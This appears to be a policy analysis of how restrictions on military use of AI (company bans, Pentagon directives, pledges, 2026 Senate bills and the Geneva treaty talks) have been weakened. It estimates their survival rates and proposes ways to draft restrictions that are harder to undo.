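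No breach of the policy is publicly known, but outsiders can learn little from this because they cannot inspect the command system and have seen no public sign that anyone in government has pushed to let software order a launch. The position was also easy to hold abroad. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that Biden and China both supported it. A harder test would come if commanders argued that an incoming attack left too little time for a human decision. Trump's removal of the broader ban does not show that the Pentagon plans to automate anything, but it leaves the executive branch with one fewer public rule to change if it ever wants to.

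Some members of Congress want to write a prohibition into law. In March 2026, the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office proposed banning the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, on the ground that the decision belongs to the commander in chief alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act for fiscal 2027 contains a similar ban. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft does not forbid using AI in choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate version had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

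### The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

In July 2018 more than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals pledged to "neither participate in nor support" building, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018) organized the pledge, named Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among the signatories, and still keeps the text on its website. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* describes these weapons as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", which is close to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

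Many signatories had nothing to give up by making the promise. University College London and the Swedish AI Society, for example, did not sell weapons, so their compliance is not comparable to that of Anthropic, which lost its defense work.

Among the companies that now sell AI to the military, Musk's xAI and, reportedly, Google have accepted "lawful use" terms that could extend to autonomous weapons, though Google's terms reportedly include a loosely worded limit on them. Hassabis, who personally signed the pledge, co-wrote the 2025 post announcing Google's new principles, which no longer included the weapons ban.

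Critics can argue that a company "supports" the use of such weapons when it sells a model on these terms and gives up the right to object. The companies could reply that selling a general-purpose model is not taking part in a weapons program, and no public evidence shows that either model has selected and attacked targets by itself. It is also unclear who made the promise, since Google DeepMind, which signed in 2018, is only one part of Google, and Musk signed as an individual five years before xAI existed. The pledge has no body to settle these questions. The critics have the better reading of "support", because the word would add little to "participate" if it covered only direct work on a weapon, but this does not prove a breach.

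### The robot makers' letter of 2022

In October 2022 six robot makers promised in a letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Clearpath had also signed the 2018 pledge. According to The Robot Report, the letter followed videos of armed robots, including some of the signatories' own models. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, blamed "makeshift efforts by individuals" and called for laws against such misuse.

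ANYbotics still had the letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* on its website in July 2026, and Boston Dynamics was still featuring press coverage of it in March.

It is harder to tell whether the companies have kept their word. A video of a robot dog carrying a rifle does not show that its maker broke the promise, because a buyer can add the gun. Stronger evidence would be a sales record, a support contract or a mounting kit from the manufacturer. The signatories promised to review customers' intended uses only when possible, so they could miss a distributor's resale.

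The letter still allows a good deal of military business. A company can sell an army unarmed robots for scouting or bomb disposal without breaking its pledge, and a machine designed as a weapon from the start is arguably not a general-purpose robot. The letter is useful against the misuse that prompted it, since a manufacturer can refuse parts and software updates to a buyer who arms its product. A large order from a military that wanted the robots armed would be a harder test, and no signatory is publicly known to have turned one down.

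## Estimating whether a restriction will be weakened

A reader can estimate how long a restriction will last by starting from how long similar restrictions have lasted and adjusting for the pressures on this one, though nobody can forecast a single case with confidence. The table lists eleven restrictions as they stood on December 5, 2026. A "powerful buyer" here includes a government's own armed forces.

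| Restriction | Published | Weakened | Years | Powerful buyer wanted the banned use | Rivals already allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use | February 2023 | January 2024 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | July 2023 | November 2024 | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | August 2025 | Still standing | 1.3 | Yes | Probably |
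| Anthropic's ban on cyber operations by government users | June 2024 | By January 2026 | 1.6 | Yes | Unclear |
| President Biden's bans for national security agencies | October 2024 | June 2026 | 1.6 | Unclear | Not applicable |
| Section 1638, the statute on nuclear safeguards | December 2024 | Still standing | 1.9 | No public sign | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | June 2024 | Still standing | 2.5 | Yes | Yes |
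| Robot makers' letter | October 2022 | Still standing | 4.2 | No public sign | Unclear |
| Google's bans on weapons and surveillance work | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Pledge against lethal autonomous weapons | July 2018 | Still standing | 8.4 | For a few signatories | Yes |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 | January 2023 | 10.2 | Yes | Not applicable |

Some of the starting dates are judgment calls. OpenAI merged its older policies in February 2023, and its ban may go back further. Microsoft says its rule is more than two decades old, but it first cited the rule publicly in August 2025. The list also leaves out private promises. Fortune (2024) reported that Google promised not to put DeepMind's AI to military use when it bought the AI laboratory in 2014, but Google published no text that a reader could date or compare.

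### A large buyer wants the banned use

A company loses no money by restricting a use of its AI until someone offers to pay for that use. The Pentagon can pay a great deal. Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* reports that President Trump was pushing for a $1 trillion defense budget in 2025. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent describes would add another customer.

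Few AI companies seem to rule out military work on principle. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) draws on interviews with people at commercial AI firms, nearly all of whom discussed ethics, but none of whom called military use an absolute deal breaker. Some said their firms considered how commercial customers would react, so Pentagon money probably matters less to a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere.

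Powerful buyers clearly wanted the banned use in seven of the eleven cases, and five of those seven restrictions weakened. The exceptions are Microsoft's rule and Anthropic's last two bans. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any major AI company has resisted any government. Google's case is a partial exception, because the Pentagon already wanted its help in 2018 and the ban still lasted almost seven years. A willing buyer therefore makes weakening more likely but doesn't help much in predicting when it will happen. Buyer demand would look like a much worse predictor if companies began dropping restrictions that no customer had complained about.

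### Competitors accept it

Once competitors sell a service that a company has banned, the company's refusal no longer keeps the service from the customer. If its managers lift the ban, they can tell critics that they are only doing what everyone else does. Nolan (2026) points out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google can now make this argument about its classified Pentagon deal. Competitors also make a company that refuses easier to replace. The Next Web concluded that the Pentagon's agreements with seven other companies had made Anthropic's military contribution replaceable.

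OpenAI loosened its rules in January 2024, Anthropic in June, Meta in November and Google the following February. This sequence fits the explanation that the companies copied each other, but it could also have happened simply because the same buyer approached all of them as their models became useful for the same military tasks. Google also kept its ban for years while Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services to the Pentagon.

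Anthropic kept its last two bans after xAI and OpenAI had signed. Being the only company to refuse can be an advantage with customers and recruits who care about the issue. A better test of whether competition weakens restrictions would compare companies under equal pressure from a buyer, some whose competitors had given in and some whose competitors had not. If both groups weakened their restrictions equally fast, competition would not be the cause.

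### The government changes or applies pressure

Trump rescinded Biden's bans 19 months after their publication. This is the clearest evidence that a change of government predicts weakening, but the bans were in a document that the president controls. Section 1638 survived the same change of government. So did the safety commitments that Biden's White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody undid them when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Directive 3000.09 outlasted two changes of party before the Pentagon loosened it.

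Most of the companies loosened their rules before Trump's election victory, though Quartz dates the shift to that victory. OpenAI and Anthropic did so under Biden, and Meta announced its exception the day before the election. Only Google's deletion clearly came afterward.

Direct government pressure can also weaken a restriction. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) saw the dispute as a sign of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes it as a dispute over authority, and treats autonomous weapons policy as a matter for governments and democracies, not vendors. A reader who agrees may welcome a weakened restriction, but pressure is still a reason to expect one. So far the pressure has not changed Anthropic's two bans, although other vendors may have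 taken it as a warning.

A new government can also weaken a restriction in practice without changing its text. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. A change of government would look like a less reliable predictor if the next Democratic president kept Trump's memorandum, or if Trump's own new governance policy restored most of Biden's bans.

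### Staff lose influence

AI companies compete for a small number of skilled engineers, so employees can put pressure on them by threatening to resign. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees signed a petition. In 2026 the letter against its classified work gathered about a thousand signatures, and Google went ahead with the work.

A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made organizing harder. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the contract because management had never clearly announced it. These are critics' views, but they describe changes an outsider can look for: layoffs, closed discussion channels and deals that staff learn about from the press.

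Employees' influence over a company protects a restriction only if they use it for that purpose. OpenAI is the best example. In November 2023 most of its staff threatened to resign and won the return of Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed as chief executive. Less than two months later the company deleted its ban on military use, and no comparable staff revolt followed.

Employee protests still succeed when others add pressure. In early 2026 OpenAI faced internal dissent, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and it amended its Pentagon contract within days. Microsoft acted against the Israeli unit after staff protests and a newspaper investigation.

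### The wording is very broad

A ban may be weakened sooner if it covers uses that the company is happy to allow. OpenAI's ban covered paperwork and Meta's covered repair manuals, and these were the two shortest-lived restrictions in the table. Anthropic's two narrow bans have lasted longer, as did Google's weapons ban, which covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people.

Wording can also be vague, and a vague restriction may last for decades because nothing clearly breaks it. The Pentagon has kept its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. Vague wording also caused problems for Wang and colleagues when they scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments. Two researchers separately judged whether each company had published evidence of meeting each of 30 requirements. They agreed on only 76 percent of the 480 judgments, and ambiguous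 wording was one of the main reasons they disagreed. The average company met 53 percent of the requirements, but a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got no credit.

Precise wording can become vague later. In one version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind defined a threshold as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research from 2020–2024 rates. The next version removed the number and the dates, and Google DeepMind described the thresholds as "sharpened" when announcing it. A precise rule is easier to police but not necessarily harder to revise. If narrow bans turned out to fail as quickly as broad ones, a ban's breadth would be a poor predictor of whether it will be weakened.

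### The author can change the text alone, at no cost

Section 1638 is the only restriction in the table that cannot be weakened without the agreement of people outside the organization it restricts, so the eleven cases cannot show how much difference outside approval makes. Estimating that difference requires research on other voluntary promises.

Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,041 companies with carbon emissions targets that ended in 2020. Nine percent of the companies missed their targets, and 31 percent of the targets disappeared. The media covered only three of the failures, and the researchers found no significant market reaction. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that journalists were more likely to report an outcome when the company itself disclosed it. Military AI gets more attention,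 and The Intercept found OpenAI's deletion within two days. But bad publicity did not make OpenAI, Meta or Google restore their old text.

AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they handle catastrophic risks, are a closer comparison. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. About 43 percent of the commitments in the earlier versions were weakened, removed or moved to another document in the next version. Of the meaningful changes to existing commitments, 75 percent went in this direction. The companies' accounts did not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings or 52 percent of the improvements. A forecaster who relies on announcements will therefore count too few weakenings.

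These figures need some caution because companies also added 173 new commitments in the same revisions, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. Language models also did much of the coding, and no one other than Zhu checked it independently. The pattern does agree with a review by The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, which found that most of the 16 companies that made promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not met every part of them. The group's later article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, concluded that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to put the release first.

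*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's classic study of promises without penalties, examined the US chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The code had no outside inspections, and at the time of the study the association had not expelled anyone for breaking it. Companies that polluted more than similar rivals were more likely to be members. Members then cut their pollution no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly.

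Later studies disagree about the program's effects, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted similar disagreement about voluntary schemes generally. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method.

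One plausible reason for the difference is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, an AI company is more likely to keep a promise that protects it from embarrassment, such as not putting an unreliable model in a weapon, than one that protects strangers from surveillance.

Outside checks alone may not fix the problem. The industry made independent certification compulsory in 2005, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no statistically significant effect on accidents. But Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that later research suggested the reforms had helped, and that effective programs need a way to punish members who break the rules. The predictor would fail if restrictions that require outside approval weakened as often as those that don't.

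### War makes the use urgent

In a war, a commander can argue that a limit will lead to deaths this week, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and may come later. Directive 3000.09 accommodates this argument by letting the deputy secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need. The D.C. Circuit judges also gave weight to the war when they refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April 2026.

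Even so, this is the least supported of the seven predictors. All four companies that loosened their rules did so before the 2026 war with Iran. During that war, Central Command used Claude to identify targets even though Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to stop using it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept. The military's urgent need led it to keep using a product that came with restrictions, at least for a time. War can also bring scrutiny that strengthens a restriction. Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit during the fighting in Gaza, after reporters revealed what the unit stored.

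Wars elsewhere may have had an indirect effect by persuading executives that democracies need better weapons, but this would be hard to separate from the effect of larger defense budgets. Stronger evidence that war predicts weaker limits would be a company or government that loosened a published limit during a war, gave the war as the reason, and had resisted the same change in peacetime.

### When narrowing a ban corrects a mistake

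Some weakenings improve a rule. Companies wrote their first bans before they knew how armed forces would use their products, and they probably never meant to ban translating a repair manual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that some revisions may reflect learning that the original commitments were poorly calibrated, but notes that outsiders can hardly tell which ones do without a change log. On this view, the short lives of the first bans are weak evidence of how long better-written replacements will last.

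If the view is right, we should expect a company to narrow its rule once and then keep the new one. Anthropic roughly did this when it gave up most of its limits for the military and accepted a heavy loss to keep two. OpenAI fits less well, because within eleven months of narrowing its rule on weapons it joined a drone defense project that stretched the new one. Google's case is the hardest to explain this way, because its list was fairly narrow from the start and the company deleted all of it.

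Forecasters should decide which part of a restriction they care about. If they are worried about machines that choose whom to kill, they will make the record of these restrictions look worse than it is by counting as a failure a company's decision to let the military use its AI for paperwork.

### Calculating how long restrictions last

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the standard way to handle the five restrictions in the table that are still standing. It includes each of them in the count for as long as it has lasted so far, then removes it. Averaging the lifetimes in the table would be misleading because nobody knows how long these five will last, and dropping them would be worse.

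The calculation goes through the ages at which restrictions were weakened, from youngest to oldest. At each age, it multiplies the previous surviving share by (1 − d/n), where d is the number of restrictions weakened at that age and n is the number still standing and under observation just before.

| Age in years | d | n | 1 − d/n | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 91% |
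| 1.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 1.6 | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 61% |
| 6.7 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 41% |
| 10.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Nine restrictions remained after Meta's exception, but n is 8 in the next row because Microsoft's rule has been public for just 1.3 years and so provides no data at 1.6 years. Google's ban ended when only three restrictions had been observed for that long, so its removal had a large effect on the result. The final zero means only that the oldest restriction in the list was eventually weakened.

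On these figures, about 61 percent of restrictions last five years without being weakened, and half are weakened within 6.7 years. If we leave out the restrictions that were kept and count only the six that were weakened, those figures fall to 33 percent and 1.6 years. Other reasonable choices also affect the estimate.

| Cases used | Share surviving five years |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 61% |
| Only the six that weakened | 33% |
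| All eleven, with OpenAI's ban dated from February 2021 | 57% |
| All eleven, treating OpenAI's and Meta's changes as corrections | 80% |
| Only the six company rules | 44% |

Chance adds further uncertainty. Greenwood's formula, a common way to calculate the standard error, multiplies the surviving share by the square root of the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over each time a restriction was weakened, where d is the number weakened at that time and n is the number still tracked and not yet weakened just before it. Here the standard error is about 15 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95 percent range of 31 to 91 percent for the five-year figure. This range is too narrow because the formula assumes that the cases are independent, but two of them are Anthropic's and the Pentagon pressured most of the companies.

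### Why the recent rate is more worrying

The calculation also assumes that the chance of a restriction being weakened depends on its age rather than the calendar year. The table suggests the opposite, because all six weakenings happened between January 2023 and June 2026, whether the restriction was one year old or ten.

Before 2023, the listed restrictions had been in force for a combined total of about 19 years, with no weakenings. The total since then is about 21 years, with six weakenings, or 0.28 for each year that a restriction was in force. If that rate continued, a restriction would have about a one in four chance of being weakened each year, and 24 percent would last five years without being weakened, compared with 61 percent in the first calculation.

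The recent rate is probably the better guide for a company that sells powerful AI models, because the Pentagon's demand for them is new and still growing. But it may be too high, because the 2023 cutoff was chosen by looking at when the weakenings happened. With six events, the yearly chance of a weakening could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 46 percent.

Anthropic's last two bans are an example of how to use these numbers. The recent rate implies a 43 percent chance that the company will weaken at least one of them by December 2028. A buyer wants the banned uses, competitors allow them, and the government has applied severe pressure, but the rate already includes some cases with these conditions, so they justify only a small increase. However, Anthropic has already faced consequences for refusing to weaken the bans, and much of its public reputation now depends on them. An estimate of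 about 30 percent seems fair. It should rise if Anthropic returns to classified Pentagon work under an "any lawful use" clause, and fall if the full D.C. Circuit overturns the designation.

The method is almost no help with section 1638, because the table contains only one statute, which is less than two years old. A forecast for that law depends on whether Congress has any reason to reopen it. In either case, writing down the estimate, its end date and exactly what would count as a weakening prevents anyone from redefining the result later.

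## Writing a restriction that is harder to weaken

Most of the weakened restrictions banned a use that a powerful buyer wanted. Drafters can't remove that demand, but they can choose the rule's wording, decide who has to approve a change, and make violations easier to discover. The options below start with steps a company can take alone and end with a treaty. The later ones are mostly harder to undo, but also harder to achieve.

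### Wording the prohibition

A testable prohibition describes an act so precisely that two people who know the same facts would agree on whether someone had broken it. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The ban is still in force 31 years later. Armies gave up little, because they could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. Because the ban is so narrow, it doesn't cover blindness that a lawful laser causes as a side effect.

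A rule can be precise and still use the wrong test. The defense act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The number of users is easy to count but is a poor measure of the damage a system could do. A better test is more closely tied to the harm, such as whether a person approved each target.

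### Notice, reasons and end dates

A company can log every change with its date, print the old and new wording in full, and wait a set period before the change takes effect. This takes little effort, and it lets employees and customers object while the old rule still applies. OpenAI came close to this in October 2026, when it posted its changes 30 days ahead. A summary alone is not enough because it can mislead, as when OpenAI logged the 2024 deletion of its military ban as an edit for clarity. The notice period should also apply to changes to the period itself, or the company could cut it to zero the day before a controversial edit.

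Each exception should have its own public entry, with a reason and an end date, so that it lapses unless someone justifies it again. Meta's exceptions for Llama had no entry in the policy and no announced end date. Congress has applied part of this idea to Directive 3000.09. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must send the defense committees a written, unclassified notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the rationale, the weapon and the expected duration. It may add a classified annex, and it doesn't have to tell the public. Officials can also meet a requirement to give reasons with boilerplate, as in Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic, which covered the milder alternatives in one standard sentence.

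### Approval from outside management

A company can require its board, or trustees with no financial stake, to approve any change to a restriction. An executive pressed by a buyer to loosen the restriction can then truthfully say that the decision belongs to someone else. The 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks and not military customers, had a similar rule. The board had to approve changes, in consultation with a trust whose members own no stake in the company.

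Directors may want the revenue as much as managers do, and they can lose a dispute with managers, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Outside advisers without a veto are weaker still. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted against a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. Axon then announced a plan to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. Resigning in public gave the advisers some power, but they could do it only once.

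### Contract terms that survive a policy change

A vendor can copy its restriction into each contract and state that later changes to its own policy, the customer's policy or the law do not loosen it. Both sides then have to agree to any change to the restriction. This also protects the customer, because the vendor can't tighten the rules in the middle of a contract.

A clause that relies on an outside rule should give the rule's date and state that the parties mean that version. OpenAI's contract gives the date of the Pentagon directive but doesn't state that the parties mean that version, so lawyers can dispute the date's effect. Even a well-drafted clause lasts only as long as the contract, which federal agencies can normally end whenever it suits them. The vendor has the most leverage before it signs, so a limit left for later negotiation will probably be weaker.

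### Technical enforcement on classified networks

Software can block a forbidden request before any harm happens, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward. But a filter often can't detect a request's purpose. An officer who asks a model to find vehicles in a satellite image might be planning a rescue or an airstrike.

Classified networks make this harder, because the vendor's staff may be unable to see the requests or the filter's results. Anthropic's monitor for national security customers recorded risk scores that the company could not read. President Trump's June memorandum also directs agencies to make sure no vendor can disable a system or block its use, so a filter that the vendor controls is now hard to sell to the Pentagon.

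A tamper-evident log is a more realistic request. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so deleting or altering an entry leaves a detectable mismatch. The customer keeps the log on its own network, and an inspector with a security clearance reads it later. Because the log only records use, it avoids the military's objection to losing a tool during an operation, but it also can't stop a strike. The Senate committee's draft defense act would already require records of the data and logic behind target selection.

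### Outside audit

An auditor compares conduct with the rule and reports the result. The auditor can do this with a small random sample of approvals. If 1 percent of approvals break a rule, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one violation. This works only if the log of approvals is complete and the auditor can recognize a violation from the record.

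Auditors usually have problems with access or independence. Microsoft's outside lawyers had to judge an Israeli military unit's conduct without access to its files. An auditor whom the vendor pays also has a reason to be lenient. GAO, the congressional auditor, is more independent but can't compel the Pentagon to act on its findings. An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, has clearance and legal powers, but the president can remove one, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. For a vendor, the best arrangement is probably an auditor whom both sides choose and neither can dismiss alone.

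### Joint commitments and antitrust law

If rival vendors adopt the same limit, no manager can argue that a competitor will do the work anyway. The 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons and the robot makers' 2022 letter committed their signers to shared limits but set no penalties for breaking them. A binding agreement would be stronger, but in the United States it could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

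Good motives may not protect companies from antitrust liability for a joint restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city of Washington paid them more. AI vendors could distinguish that case, since the lawyers stood to earn more from their boycott and the vendors would be giving up sales. But a joint refusal to sell to a government is similar enough to worry any company's lawyers.

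It is safer for each company to announce its own limit without any agreement, or for competitors to lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a plan. But the department belongs to the same executive branch that wants the banned use.

### Procurement rules

A government can put the limit in its own buying rules. Every vendor then faces the same terms, so none loses business by accepting them, and the antitrust problem disappears. Congress has already used buying rules to impose flat bans. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2019 act effectively barred the government from using certain Chinese telecommunications companies, including Huawei and ZTE, and the fiscal 2026 act bans foreign AI products such as DeepSeek.

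Congress has been much vaguer about the Pentagon's own conduct. Section 1533 of the 2026 act calls for a standard framework for assessing AI models that includes compliance with ethical principles, but it sets no performance thresholds and leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to review its buying processes to bring in the newest models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, officials would coordinate the two efforts.

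A buyer can also use procurement rules to remove limits, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" order is meant to remove those set by vendors. A procurement rule is only as durable as the authority behind it, so a drafter should want it in statute.

### The 2026 bills

A statute binds the Pentagon whichever vendor it uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February prompted a series of legislative proposals. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on March 11 that Senate Democrats were working on rules for the two uses Anthropic had refused. By early June, five Senate bills had followed.

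| Proposal | Introduced | Main content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | March 17 | Bans on three uses: nuclear launch, domestic monitoring without a specific legal basis, and autonomous killing without human judgment | Not law; the Senate committee's draft has similar bans |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | June 2 | Also covers nuclear targeting and the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons | Not law |
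| Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | June 4 | Human judgment in the use of force | Not law; the committee took over substantial parts |
| Schiff's HALO Act | June 8 | Design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not law |
| Coons and Reed's bill | June 8 | Human judgment, testing and records | Main source of the committee's draft |
| Senate committee's defense act | June 10 | Puts the Pentagon's review process into law and bans AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Stalled before a Senate vote |

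Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the most useful to a drafter, because it is short and combines three prohibitions with a detailed waiver procedure. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for each case, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That last phrase closes the gap for commercially bought data that OpenAI's first contract left open. The clause also protects foreigners living in the country. The bill also forbids using AI "solely" to monitor protected activities such as protest, but this ban is weaker because an official could usually name a second purpose.

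Slotkin's bill prohibits lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but neither the bill nor Directive 3000.09 defines those levels. One critic told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to suggest the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI, and for this clause the criticism is fair. But the bill also requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the version of the directive "dated January 25, 2023". This would hold the Pentagon to that version even if it issued a looser one.

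The waiver is much stricter than the directive's. Only the secretary could grant it, for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to notify Congress within five days, and would also have to certify that the weapon was no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained people doing the same job under the same conditions.

This is a rare example of a testable standard for autonomy, but reliable figures for human error in combat may not exist. Also, a machine that matches the human error rate but attacks a hundred times as many targets makes a hundred times as many mistakes. The secretary could renew the waiver every year without limit. The list of what each notice must contain also mistakenly refers to paragraph 1 of the waiver section instead of paragraph 2, which requires the notice.

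Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill went further and had less support. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined it and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority included most of Democratic leaders Coons and Reed's text in the committee's draft, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Coons and Reed's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, and it requires weapons to comply with Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

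The draft also includes plans for a new drone command, which a congressional staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) would get limited authority to buy weapons and some authority to test them. An organization that tests what it buys has a reason to be lenient, so the final text should make clear that the Pentagon's independent test office keeps ultimate authority over testing.

A proposed House amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. A spending ban has more force than a policy statement because officials who violate it can also break a separate law that carries criminal penalties. But the government argues that it needs no warrant for data it buys, so this wording might not cover the practice that worried Anthropic.

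All of this depends on the annual defense act, one of the few bills that Congress treats as compulsory. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on July 14 by 50 to 46, with 60 needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it because they objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The AI limits had bipartisan backing in committee but stalled because of a separate dispute, which is the risk of attaching a limit to a much larger bill. By early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no compromise between the two chambers.

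### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty would apply the same limit to rival armies, which answers the argument that restraint only helps an opponent. The 128 members of the CCW held a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. They did not agree to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

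The fullest account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), favors a treaty. A clear majority of states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) acts only by consensus, so supporters kept softening the text to win over Russia and the United States.

| When | Wording under discussion |
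|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

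The final wording commits the members to more talks but leaves the content and legal status of the result unsettled. They could still adopt it as a binding protocol, but any one of them could block that. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames both the United States and Russia, but the specific objections in Løvold's account of the last night are Russian. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

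Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW without the holdouts, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A treaty without them would not bind the armies that worry its supporters most, but it could bind their allies and companies based in allied countries. Supporters of the CCW can fairly reply that a weaker rule covering the major powers might protect more people, but after this conference they have no evidence that the CCW will produce one.

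### Who should decide

The Pentagon believes that elected officials set the limits and soldiers carry them out. A defense official told NOTUS that the people who use an AI tool and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for keeping its use lawful. Few people in the debate dispute this where the law is clear. They disagree about what should happen where the law sets no rules, as is largely the case for using AI to analyze data the government has bought.

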